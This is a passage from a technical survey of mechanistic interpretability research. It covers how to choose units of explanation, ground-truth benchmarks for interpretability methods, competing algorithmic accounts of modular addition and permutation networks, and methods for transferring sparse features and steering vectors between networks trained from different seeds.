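Joshi and colleagues also graded 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supports. The figure is rough because they had to decide how strong a claim verbs such as "encodes" make. Their rule would have prevented some of the confusion in the earlier evidence, such as treating stability between a tool's random seeds as stability between networks. The rule helps less with finding the equivalence class, because nobody can list all the explanations of a language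 model as Méloux and colleagues did for XOR.

### Choosing a unit for a job

The other constructive answer is to treat units as tools. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should pick measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. By that standard, a direction that reliably detects deception is useful whether or not it is the network's "real" unit.

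The right size of unit depends on the job. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, with circuits made of neurons. The component circuits were consistent across examples of a task, but circuits for unrelated tasks used largely the same MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific to their task but varied from example to example. Neither gives a good general account of how the model does the task, though components might suit someone looking for parts of the model that many tasks share, and neurons might suit someone who wants to alter one answer.

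Joshi and colleagues object that success on a measurable task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. A deception detector that responds to nervous wording can work on the test prompts and then miss a calmly worded lie. To know whether this will happen, we have to rule out other explanations of the detector's success, which raises again the question that pragmatism was supposed to avoid.

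The choice of unit depends on our purpose, but it isn't arbitrary, because some units serve a given purpose better than others and experiments can show which. One purpose is cross-seed causal transfer, in which a researcher studies network A to predict what an intervention will do in network B. A unit that works only in A is the wrong choice for this, however useful it is in A. A company that needs to monitor just one model might reasonably pick that unit and repeat the search after each training run.

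### A set of explanations as the unit

Perhaps the whole equivalence class could be the unit, just as a point on a map is a single point even though its coordinates differ from one system to another. Joshi and colleagues similarly hold that evidence identifies the structure shared by all members of the class, and that the individual variables are only coordinates for it.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) applies the idea to whole algorithms. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks without interpreting them, Sun and Toneva make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour. They then measure how often a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same network than to those of a variant of the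 other network. The score is 1 if this happens half the time, because the two sets of variants are then indistinguishable, and 0 if it always happens.

They tested the score on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six networks by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore captured degrees of similarity that a yes-or-no test would miss.

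For trained language models, the method still has the original problem. Sun and Toneva made variants by changing the parts outside a published circuit, but if several circuits pass the usual tests, which parts are outside depends on the circuit the researcher starts from. They also concede that equivalence makes sense only at a chosen level of detail, since their definition gives absurd results without one.

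A set can serve as a unit only if its members are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to find a circuit and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. However, it cites other work in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found that circuits can also differ between network seeds, even in the number of parts they need.

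Vectors that are interchangeable in one network may not be interchangeable after they are mapped to a network trained from another seed. Suppose v and v + v₀ have the same effect in network A because A's later layers ignore v₀. A mapping M turns them into Mv and Mv + Mv₀ in network B. If B's later layers respond to Mv₀, the two vectors have different effects there, and T might be 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other. To claim that the whole set transfers, a researcher should therefore map several of its members, chosen to be as different as possible, and report T for each.

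## Why the true mechanism is hard to check

A programmer can test a decompiler by compiling a known program, decompiling the result and comparing it with the source code. An ordinary trained network has no source code to compare against, because nobody wrote its algorithm.

The network's behaviour can't replace the missing source, because two networks can agree on every input and use different neurons. Even a tiny network for XOR can have thousands of explanations that fit it. Researchers therefore use other tests, but these often rely on the same tools that produced the explanation. They train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct activations, then cite its good reconstructions as evidence that it found real features. Distributed alignment search picks the directions whose swaps work best, and researchers then treat the success of those swaps as evidence for the variable. Testing on new prompts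 shows whether a result generalises, but not whether good reconstructions or successful swaps reliably indicate a unit. To find that out, researchers need cases where they already know the answer.

### Networks built to a known program

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. A researcher might compile a program that sorts a list by counting, for each entry, how many others are smaller. If a method for finding circuits then misses the part of the network that holds the counts, the method is at fault. Researchers can also replace parts of a trained network with compiled ones to test whether they understand what the original parts did.

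The drawback is that these weights don't come from training. If a compiler gives each variable its own coordinates, a method that inspects one coordinate at a time will find them all, but it may fail on a trained network that stores its variables in overlapping directions. Compiled networks are also less efficient and less expressive than ordinary transformers, and *Tracr* acknowledges that compiling full language models is probably not feasible.

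*InterpBench* (2024) gets more natural weights through interchange intervention training. The researcher chooses where a causal variable should be, rather than searching for it in a trained network, and trains the network until swaps there have the predicted effect. InterpBench uses a stricter version that also penalizes any effect of other components on the output. It contains 85 networks that match Tracr programs and one that matches a simplified version of a circuit researchers had proposed for GPT-2, on sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. This last network's residual stream has 64 coordinates, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

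The known program describes less of these networks than of a compiled one. Its variables correspond to whole attention heads and MLP layers, so training determines what each component should pass on but not how the neurons inside compute it. Training also tests only a sample of the possible swaps. A network might combine the intended route with a second one that gives the same outputs on those swaps, and a method that correctly reported the second route would get a lower score. Good results on such networks, as on the toy models for parameter decomposition, show that a method can work under favourable conditions. Bad results are more informative, because a method that fails when the mechanism is simple and known is unlikely to do better on a language model.

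### Known features in invented activations

Researchers can also generate artificial activations instead of taking them from a network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 coordinates and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, in varying amounts. They trained four types of SAE on these activations and gave each the correct numbers of latents and active latents, which nobody knows for a real network.

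In the easier version of the test, every feature was equally common. TopK SAEs found 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, had a latent with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the harder version, the most common features could appear in one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. This is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features, while the other three found only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

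The 99.9 per cent shows that the equally common features could be found. The usual guarantee that a sparse description is unique doesn't cover this case, because for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions it applies to at most five active features. One kind of SAE recovered the features anyway, so the other three failed because of how they were designed or trained, and the failure didn't show in their reconstruction scores. The difficulty also depends on how crowded the space is. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs recovered most of their artificial features, but with about three features per coordinate instead of 32.

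Artificial activations can't test the theory behind SAEs, because they are built to fit it, as sparse sums of directions. Recovering those directions would not show that a language model stores its features this way. Failure is again easier to interpret, since here the SAEs failed even though the theory was true of the data. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial features occur independently of each other, unlike those of real networks, and expect more realistic data to be harder.

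### Scores that near-random directions can reach

Korznikov and colleagues measured how well an SAE can score on real activations when its ability to learn features is restricted. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its latents' directions fixed at random values. The second kept its encoder weights fixed at random values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. The third, called soft-frozen, could adjust its latents' directions, but each had to stay at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

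The soft-frozen version came close to full training on every measure. With JumpReLU SAEs, it explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for full training. With BatchTopK SAEs, a language model that read descriptions of the latents predicted which texts would activate them with 88 per cent accuracy for the soft-frozen version and 90 per cent for the fully trained one. On a test of causal editing, such as changing the country of Paris from France to Japan without changing the language its people speak, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

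These results show that a high score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found a network's own features. But a soft-frozen direction is only partly random. If it keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. An SAE with 73,728 latents to adjust can therefore still learn a lot.

Fully random directions did noticeably worse on reconstruction, where they explained 58 per cent of the variance, and on causal editing, where they scored 0.57 to 0.62. They matched full training at detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from a single latent. At one setting, both versions were right 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With so many latents, some will track any given concept by chance. Reconstruction and editing therefore measure something that training adds, but they don't show whether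 an SAE has the right features or merely useful ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations and not as a verdict against SAEs.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Another approach is to study networks small enough for researchers to examine every weight, on tasks that mathematicians understand completely. The standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The networks below add modulo 59, as if the clock had 59 hours.

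Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers trained on this task seemed to use what researchers now call the clock algorithm. The network places each number on a circle, adds the two angles, and scores each candidate answer higher the closer it is to the resulting angle. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

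In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described another algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies at 195 degrees, 0.97 from the centre. These midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it, and the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1 is also on that line. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the midpoint is on, or from the pair of opposite pizza slices it falls into.

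For a candidate answer c, the two algorithms give the logits

clock = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w = 2πk/59, where the frequency k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 58 wind around the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for opposite numbers. On an ordinary clock, for example, 3 + 9 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints lie at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

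The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant and so couldn't multiply. In the network with constant attention, the correct logit depended on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When they kept only one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in that network's logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

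Zhong and colleagues also measured gradient symmetry, the cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b. It should be close to 1 for the pizza algorithm and lower for the clock algorithm. The averages were 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with standard attention. They concluded that small changes in the architecture, or even in the initial weights, could lead networks to learn different algorithms for the same task.

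### Whether the two algorithms are one

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two ways to carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. It compares that algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

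Since 59 is prime, it can't be split up in this way, but each frequency gives a rougher kind of list. The three main circles in the constant-attention network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. At frequency 17, increasing a candidate by 7 moves it only 6 degrees around the circle, because 7 × 17 is one more than 2 × 59. If c is the right answer, c + 7 and c − 7 therefore score almost as high as c on this circle. Candidates 20 apart are similarly close together at frequency 3, as are candidates 4 apart at frequency 44. Adding the clock scores from all three circles gives 3 for the correct answer and 0.99 − 0.62 + 0.19 = 0.56 for c + 7.

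A few frequencies are therefore enough. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound showing that five random frequencies modulo 59 give the right answer a lead of at least 0.5 with 90 per cent probability. Small transformers usually learn three to seven frequencies on this task. The number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. McCracken and colleagues could also replace neurons with simple combinations of waves in many networks of different depths without reducing accuracy.

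This claim is about the level of description, so it is compatible with some networks using clock circuits and others using pizza circuits, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by many of the same researchers, argues that clock circuits don't arise in ordinary training at all. The researchers grouped the neurons that respond to the same frequency and plotted the inputs to their nonlinear functions for every pair of numbers. The points would lie on a circle if the network added angles, and would spread over a disc if it averaged embeddings. They formed a disc even in a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each architecture and found that neurons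 responded most strongly in very similar places with constant and standard attention.

Their appendix suggests that the two kinds of network aren't quite the same. A few neurons in the standard transformers also respond to a + b directly, as in the clock algorithm. The architectures still differ clearly in gradient symmetry, with a distance of 0.78, compared with a maximum of 1.35 between any two architectures. The distance for where neurons respond most strongly was 0.03, compared with a maximum of 0.29. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that neither of the two measures Zhong and colleagues proposed always separates the architectures. There is good evidence that the first layer of neurons mostly receives a disc in both kinds of network, but standard attention seems to add something the disc doesn't capture.

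An abstract description that covers both algorithms leaves out information we need to predict the effects of interventions. Suppose a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle with frequency 17. Removing that circle lowers the correct logit by about 0.03 in a pure pizza network and by 1 in a pure clock network. Someone who knew only that both networks follow the approximate remainder theorem couldn't predict this difference.

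### Two accounts of the same permutations

The dispute over permutations is sharper because both sides studied the same architecture and task. The network is given two rearrangements of five objects and must output which of the 120 possible rearrangements has the same effect as doing both in a row. Permutations, like the numbers on a clock, form a group, which is a set whose elements can be combined and undone. Unlike adding numbers on a clock, combining two permutations can give a different result depending on which comes first.

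Chughtai, Chan and Nanda explained these networks with representation theory in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that combining two elements amounts to multiplying their matrices. The clock algorithm is a simple case, because one rotation after another adds their angles. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, summarise the proposed algorithm in three steps:

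1. Turn the two inputs x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply the matrices to get ρ(xy).
3. Score each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹), which is highest for the correct answer.

In one representation by 4 × 4 matrices, the trace of a permutation's matrix is one less than the number of objects the permutation leaves in place. The correct z scores 4, because undoing it returns all five objects to their places, while a z that differs from the correct answer by a swap of two objects scores 2.

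Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. One neuron they describe detects whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to some place, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 respectively. The second permutation moves whatever is in some place to place 5, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for that place, in the same order. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the two places are the same, in which case object 1 ends up in place 5.

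If the first permutation moves object 1 to place 2 and the second moves place 4 to place 5, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron fires and lowers the logits of the 24 permutations that would move object 1 to place 5, relative to the others. These 24 permutations form a coset. When the sum is negative, the neuron stays off, and another neuron with the opposite signs lowers those logits instead. The 25 combinations of an object and a place are enough to identify any permutation.

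On this account, the network rules out sets of answers and doesn't need to multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues report that understanding why the two interpretations differed took extensive effort. They conclude that being confident about an interpretation is very difficult even in such a simple setting.

### An attempt to decide by proof

Wu and colleagues found that both accounts were right about individual neurons. In all the networks they examined, each neuron used a single representation and also treated the members of a coset almost alike. They prove that a function g → f(g) has both properties exactly when it can be written as

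f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b

where b belongs to a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For the 4 × 4 representation, these can be five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. A complete circuit then needs at least 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors.

This explained a puzzling earlier result, that networks learn this representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest suitable set for the other representation has 10 vectors, so a complete circuit would need 100 neurons.

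To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that turns it into a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The program works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the correct logit leads every other logit in that version.
3. Use the real weights to limit how much the two networks' logits can differ.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

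The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though the guaranteed accuracy will then usually be low. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations would also prove its accuracy, without requiring any understanding of how it works. A good explanation should therefore give a high guarantee with less computation. Computing the guarantee from this explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

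The explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 networks, and guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues then found 45 networks that clearly departed from the explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. All 100 networks had the same architecture and task but differed in their random initial weights, so an explanation that is nearly complete for one training run can fail for another.

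The guarantee from the coset account was 0 per cent for every network. This doesn't refute the account, because the program uses the worst case for anything an explanation leaves unspecified, and the coset account doesn't specify the weights exactly. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. A high guarantee is much better evidence, since it takes the real weights into account. But it concerns accuracy on ordinary inputs, and another explanation could conceivably give an equally high guarantee.

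Interventions had not settled the question either. Stander and colleagues had used a series of interventions to support the coset account. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which they knew that account couldn't hold, the results still favored it.

Each side had described a real property of the same neurons, so their disagreement was partly about emphasis. But how the neurons work together is a factual question, and Wu and colleagues argue that neither side's account was precise enough to answer it.

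Researchers continue to build on both the coset account and the representation account. McCracken and colleagues take the coset results to refute the claim that all these networks use representations in the way Chughtai and colleagues described. They conjecture that exact or approximate coset circuits occur for every group. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation account to modular multiplication, where it explains a substantial part of a transformer's logits.

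*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single representation and its complex conjugate. The proof covers networks that use a squaring activation instead of ReLU and are trained on every possible pair. The resulting neurons have the form aᵀρ(g)b, but the theorem doesn't require b to come from a small set that the matrices rearrange. It therefore supports the claim about representations more than the claim about cosets.

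For modular addition, He and colleagues also prove that a neuron's initial weights determine which frequency it learns, and that every frequency is equally likely. Addition modulo 59 has 29 frequencies. If two networks each settled on five of them at random, they would share 5 × 5 / 29, or about 0.86, on average. Both could add in exactly the same way, but a researcher who learned to change one network's answer through frequency 17 would usually find that the other network doesn't use that frequency.

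## Moving an intervention from one seed to another

Even when two networks share a frequency or a feature, they may store it along different directions, so carrying an intervention from network A to network B requires a map from A's activations to B's. In a few cases, such a map provably exists.

### A guaranteed map at the last layer

A language model multiplies its last hidden vector h by an output matrix W to get the logits. If A and B give the same logits on every input, then

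W_B h_B = W_A h_A

B's matrix has a row for each of tens of thousands of tokens but only a few hundred or a few thousand columns. If these columns are linearly independent, the logits determine h_B, and solving for it gives

h_B = (W_Bᵀ W_B)⁻¹ W_Bᵀ W_A h_A = L h_A

Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that the linear map L is unique and invertible if both networks have the same width, both matrices have independent columns and the hidden vectors span the whole space. If the output layer adds a bias to each logit, the map may need a constant shift, which makes it affine.

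Adding a vector v to h_A changes A's logits by W_A v, and adding Lv to h_B changes B's logits by exactly the same amount. Every vector would therefore transfer perfectly at this layer, including vectors that nobody would call units.

Two training runs never give exactly equal outputs. Lee and Kondor have an approximate version of the theorem for nearly equal outputs, but its error grows when some directions of the hidden vector hardly affect the logits. The theorem also doesn't show how a network arrived at its last hidden vector. If A computes "Texas" before "Austin" and B has memorised "Austin", the same L connects their last layers even though B has no unit for the state. Lee and Kondor leave the middle layers, where "Texas" would be, as an open question.

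### Variables that two models must share

Other theorems concern variables instead of layers. John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two probabilistic models that make the same predictions about some data but use different hidden variables. They ask when a variable in one model must be a function of the variables in the other.

A variable Λ in the first model is a natural latent over two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂, if the parts are independent once we know Λ and either part alone is enough to work out Λ. For example, Λ could be the language of a two-page document whose pages have nothing else in common. We can identify the language from either page, and once we know it, reading one page doesn't help us predict the other.

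Now suppose that a variable Γ in the second model also makes the two parts independent. Then Γ determines Λ. We can work out Λ from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. But once Γ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are too. Two independent quantities can only agree every time if neither varies, so fixing Γ fixes Λ. If Γ is itself a natural latent, each variable determines the other.

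"Texas" doesn't meet these conditions in the Dallas prompt, because only the word "Dallas" reveals the state. It comes closer in a long article about Texas, where many separate passages reveal the state. Even then, the theorem only guarantees that some function translates one variable into the other. That function could be arbitrarily complicated, and B's output might not depend on the translated variable. Sutter and colleagues showed that the existence of an arbitrary map means little, so a researcher still has to find a simple one and test it by intervention.

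### Five kinds of map

Researchers usually run both networks on the same text and fit a map between the activations for the same tokens. The more freely a map can change a vector, the more numbers the researcher has to fit. For two residual streams of width 512, the options are:

| Map | What it can do to a vector | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | nothing | 0 |
| Permutation | reorder its coordinates | 0, but 512! possible orders |
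| Rotation | turn or reflect it | 130,816 |
| Linear map | also stretch and shear it | 262,144 |
| Network with 2,048 hidden neurons | also bend straight lines | about 2.1 million |

Reusing an intervention directly makes sense when two networks already share their coordinates, as two fine-tuned versions of one model usually do. Because of their symmetries, a permutation is the natural choice for matching neurons, and a rotation for matching residual streams. For last layers, the theorem about them is a reason to use a linear map.

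An orthogonal Procrustes fit finds the best rotation in one step. The rows of X_A are A's activations and the rows of X_B are B's activations for the same tokens, both with their averages subtracted. If the singular value decomposition of X_Aᵀ X_B is U Σ Vᵀ, the best rotation is Q = U Vᵀ.

For example, if A's vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and B's are (0, 1) and (−2, 0), a quarter turn fits perfectly. If B's second vector were (−4, 0), no rotation could fit both, because rotations don't change lengths. A linear map could fit both, but it could also fit any other two targets, since the two starting vectors are linearly independent. At width 512, a linear map can match up to 512 independent activations perfectly with any targets, so a good fit on the data used for fitting proves nothing.

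### How a map can create the transfer it reports

Suppose A has memorised the answer to the capital question for each city. Its residual stream has perpendicular directions for "Dallas", "Houston" and "Los Angeles", but none for states. B has directions for "Texas" and "California". A linear map can send both "Dallas" and "Houston" to "Texas", and it could learn to do so from ordinary text because B's Texas direction is active whenever either city comes up.

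If the researcher now takes the change from "Dallas" to "Los Angeles" in A and maps it into B, B's state changes from Texas to California and B answers "Sacramento". The transfer score T is close to 1 even though A has no unit for the state, because the map itself encodes which state each city is in. A rotation is much less able to do this. It keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so it can't give two perpendicular city directions both a cosine above 0.71 with "Texas".

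Model stitching makes it even easier to find a map that works. The researcher runs A up to some layer, maps the result into B, runs the rest of B, and adjusts the map until B's outputs match A's. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, stitched together small networks trained to count. A map of rank two worked almost perfectly, while methods that swap only part of the state needed about four dimensions. Stitching replaces B's whole state, so for each right answer the map needs to find only one state that produces it. The map can also use information in A's state that A itself doesn't use. Grant cites work by Smith and colleagues in which networks trained on notably different tasks could be stitched together.

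Two of the controls for causal variables are useful here too: testing the map on cities left out of the fitting text, and fitting the same kind of map from an untrained copy of A. Two more apply to maps between networks:

- Replace the fitted rotation with a random one, to see whether B would respond to any vector of that length.
- Fit the map again with the tokens of one network shuffled, so that it no longer has matching pairs to learn from.

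### Rotation against a free linear map

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) measured how much better an intervention transfers when the map that carries it is given more freedom, though within a single model. Gemma4-12B-it can read a sum such as 17 + 35 as text or as an image. For each format, they used distributed alignment search to find a 22-dimensional subspace where swapping activations changes the model's answer. They then tried to carry such changes from one format to the other, and tested the maps on arithmetic problems they had not used for fitting.

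Their score has the same form as T, with 0 for a random subspace and 100 per cent for the format's own subspace. These are the averages when the operation stayed the same and only the format changed:

| Map between formats | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Direct reuse of the subspace | 53% |
| One scale factor, no rotation | 1% |
| Rotation | 72% |
| Rotation and one scale factor | 91% |
| Any linear map | 96% |

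Scaling alone does worse than direct reuse because it depends on how the axes inside each subspace are arranged. Direct reuse avoids this problem by applying one format's subspace to activations from the other format. Scaling and the other maps translate coordinates from one set of learned axes to another, and these axes are arbitrary, so a rotation has to line them up. A random rotation also failed.

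In 22 dimensions, a rotation with a scale factor has 232 parameters to fit, compared with 484 for a free linear map, and it recovers nearly as much. A researcher can therefore start with the stricter map and add parameters only where they clearly help.

The scale factors also show that a least-squares fit can make a mapped intervention slightly too weak, even when it points the right way. For addition, the factor was 0.64 from text to image and 1.28 from image to text. If the changes differed only in length, the second factor would be 1 / 0.64 = 1.56. Both factors are too small because a least-squares fit shrinks its predictions when it can't predict the changes perfectly. The cosine between predicted and actual changes was about 0.9, which accounts for the gap, and image changes were about 0.71 times as long as text changes. An intervention that is too weak would lower T, but researchers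 can avoid this by setting the length separately.

Both formats pass through the same trained weights, so this experiment can't show whether a rotation is enough between seeds.

### Nine Pythia networks and a random rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, published in May 2026 by independent researcher Jordan McCann, tests rotations on separately trained transformers. McCann claims that networks with the same architecture compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation, and that fitting this rotation is enough to transfer sparse features and steering vectors from one network to another.

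The smaller of the two models in the study has two layers, 104,448 weights and a stream of width 64. It takes a sequence of brackets of three kinds and outputs, at every position, the current bracket, how deeply it is nested and whether the sequence is still valid. McCann trained ten of these networks. Five were fully independent, and the other five shared input and output weights, which stayed fixed during training in four of them. The larger model is Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers and a stream of width 512, for which nine training runs from different seeds are public.

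McCann trained an SAE on one network and applied it to another, first directly and then after rotating the second network's activations to match the first's. The measure was

explained variance = 1 − (squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0. On Pythia, the average score for direct reuse ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative at every point after the third layer. At −2.11, the squared error is more than three times the variance. The rotation raised these scores to between 0.85 and 0.99. In the five independent bracket networks, scores were between −1.53 and −0.58 before the rotation and at least 0.965 after it.

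McCann apparently fitted and tested each rotation on the same activations. This probably matters little, because 65,536 token vectors contain far more numbers than a rotation has free parameters. The negative scores are good evidence that a researcher can't use one network's SAE directly on another.

The evidence that the rotations are uniformly random is weaker. Their average distance from the identity rotation was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for random rotations, and their angles were spread as evenly as those of random rotations. But both measurements depend only on the angles, not on which directions in one network correspond to which in the other. The data also barely constrain the fit in directions where the activations hardly vary, so that part of the rotation will look random regardless of what the networks have in common. McCann did check whether the rotations were close to reorderings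 of the axes, and they were not.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

An SAE can reconstruct vectors well even if they carry no information about brackets. McCann gave the small model's SAEs random Gaussian noise with the same average and covariance as real activations (covariance measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together). The SAEs' reconstructions of this noise scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Their reconstructions of rotated activations from the related networks scored only slightly higher, between 0.976 and 0.990. The average and covariance therefore account for most of the score. McCann reports no such comparison for Pythia.

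A useful baseline for the fitted rotation would be one that aligns only this overall shape. A researcher could match the direction in which A's activations vary most with the corresponding direction in B, then the second with the second, and so on, ignoring which activations belong to the same token. If this baseline scored as high as the fitted rotation, the fitted rotation's scores would provide no evidence of matching features.

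A better test is whether a latent fires on the same tokens in both networks. On Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's activations in the two networks was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. After the rotation, 15 to 51 per cent of latents had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore recovers some information about individual features, but a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only 19 per cent of the variation in a latent's activation, so a label that predicts when a latent fires in one network will often be wrong in another. In the small model, correlations after rotation ranged from 0.27 to 0.74, compared with at least 0.96 within a single network.

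McCann also compared the effects of whole components in the bracket networks that shared input and output weights. Each network has eight attention heads and two MLP layers. McCann replaced each component's output with its average, recorded the change in loss, and correlated the ten changes between the first network and each of the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, below the pass mark of 0.99 set before the analysis. Ten components are too few for a precise estimate, since a true correlation anywhere from roughly 0 to 0.9 could produce a value of 0.6.

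The rotation can't explain this failure, although McCann offers it as an explanation. Removing a head has exactly the same effect in a network and in a rotated copy of it, so networks that differed only by a rotation would have a correlation of 1. Either the search matched the wrong heads, or the networks divide the work differently.

### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia network and compared the directions of their latents, this time without any rotation. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a latent and its best match averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders (the lists of directions) agree across seeds, and only the encoders (which decide when each latent fires) differ.

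This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If B's residual stream were a randomly rotated version of A's, the directions of B's features would be rotated too, and the closest of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of less than 0.2 with any given direction. The decoders then couldn't both follow their networks' features and match at 0.92.

The lists may match because all the SAEs started from the same random weights. If training moved each list only slightly, they would still match, whatever the networks had learned. For example, two directions that each keep a cosine of 0.96 with a common starting point, and otherwise move independently, have a cosine of about 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92 with each other. Korznikov and colleagues have shown that SAEs can reconstruct activations almost as well as usual when their directions have to stay near a random start. McCann's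 Pythia SAEs also had little training data, with 65,536 tokens for 4,096 latents, or 16 tokens per latent, while Lim and colleagues used a billion tokens.

McCann doesn't report whether the SAEs shared their initial weights. Retraining them from different initial weights would show whether the match persists. If the shared weights caused it, the cosines should fall sharply, and any real agreement between the networks should reappear only after rotating one SAE's directions to match the other's.

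### Steering without a sign

McCann moved only three interventions between Pythia networks. They were steering vectors for sentiment, the names in a sentence, and large or small numbers. Each was the difference between the average activations for two sets of 20 sentences. McCann added them unchanged to the other networks' streams and used KL divergence to measure how far the output moved. The vectors moved the other networks' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as far as the original network's, which McCann calls inverted transfer.

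However, KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change. Suppose a model gives "good" and "bad" a probability of 0.5 each. Changing these to 0.8 and 0.2, or to 0.2 and 0.8, gives the same divergence from the original, 0.22. A large divergence therefore doesn't show that a vector for positive sentiment made another network more negative. The vector may just have disrupted the output, as an arbitrary vector of the same length might. McCann includes no comparison with random vectors, which would show how much of the effect is disruption.

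In the bracket networks, a steering vector for nesting depth did transfer, with almost the same effect in the other networks as in the one it came from. But these were the networks that shared their input and output weights, so the output layer already read depth from the same direction in all of them.

McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in another network, but reports no results for rotated vectors. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary for the forum LessWrong, McCann predicts that rotating the vectors will make them work better. This central causal claim is still untested, even though the networks and rotations needed to test it already exist.

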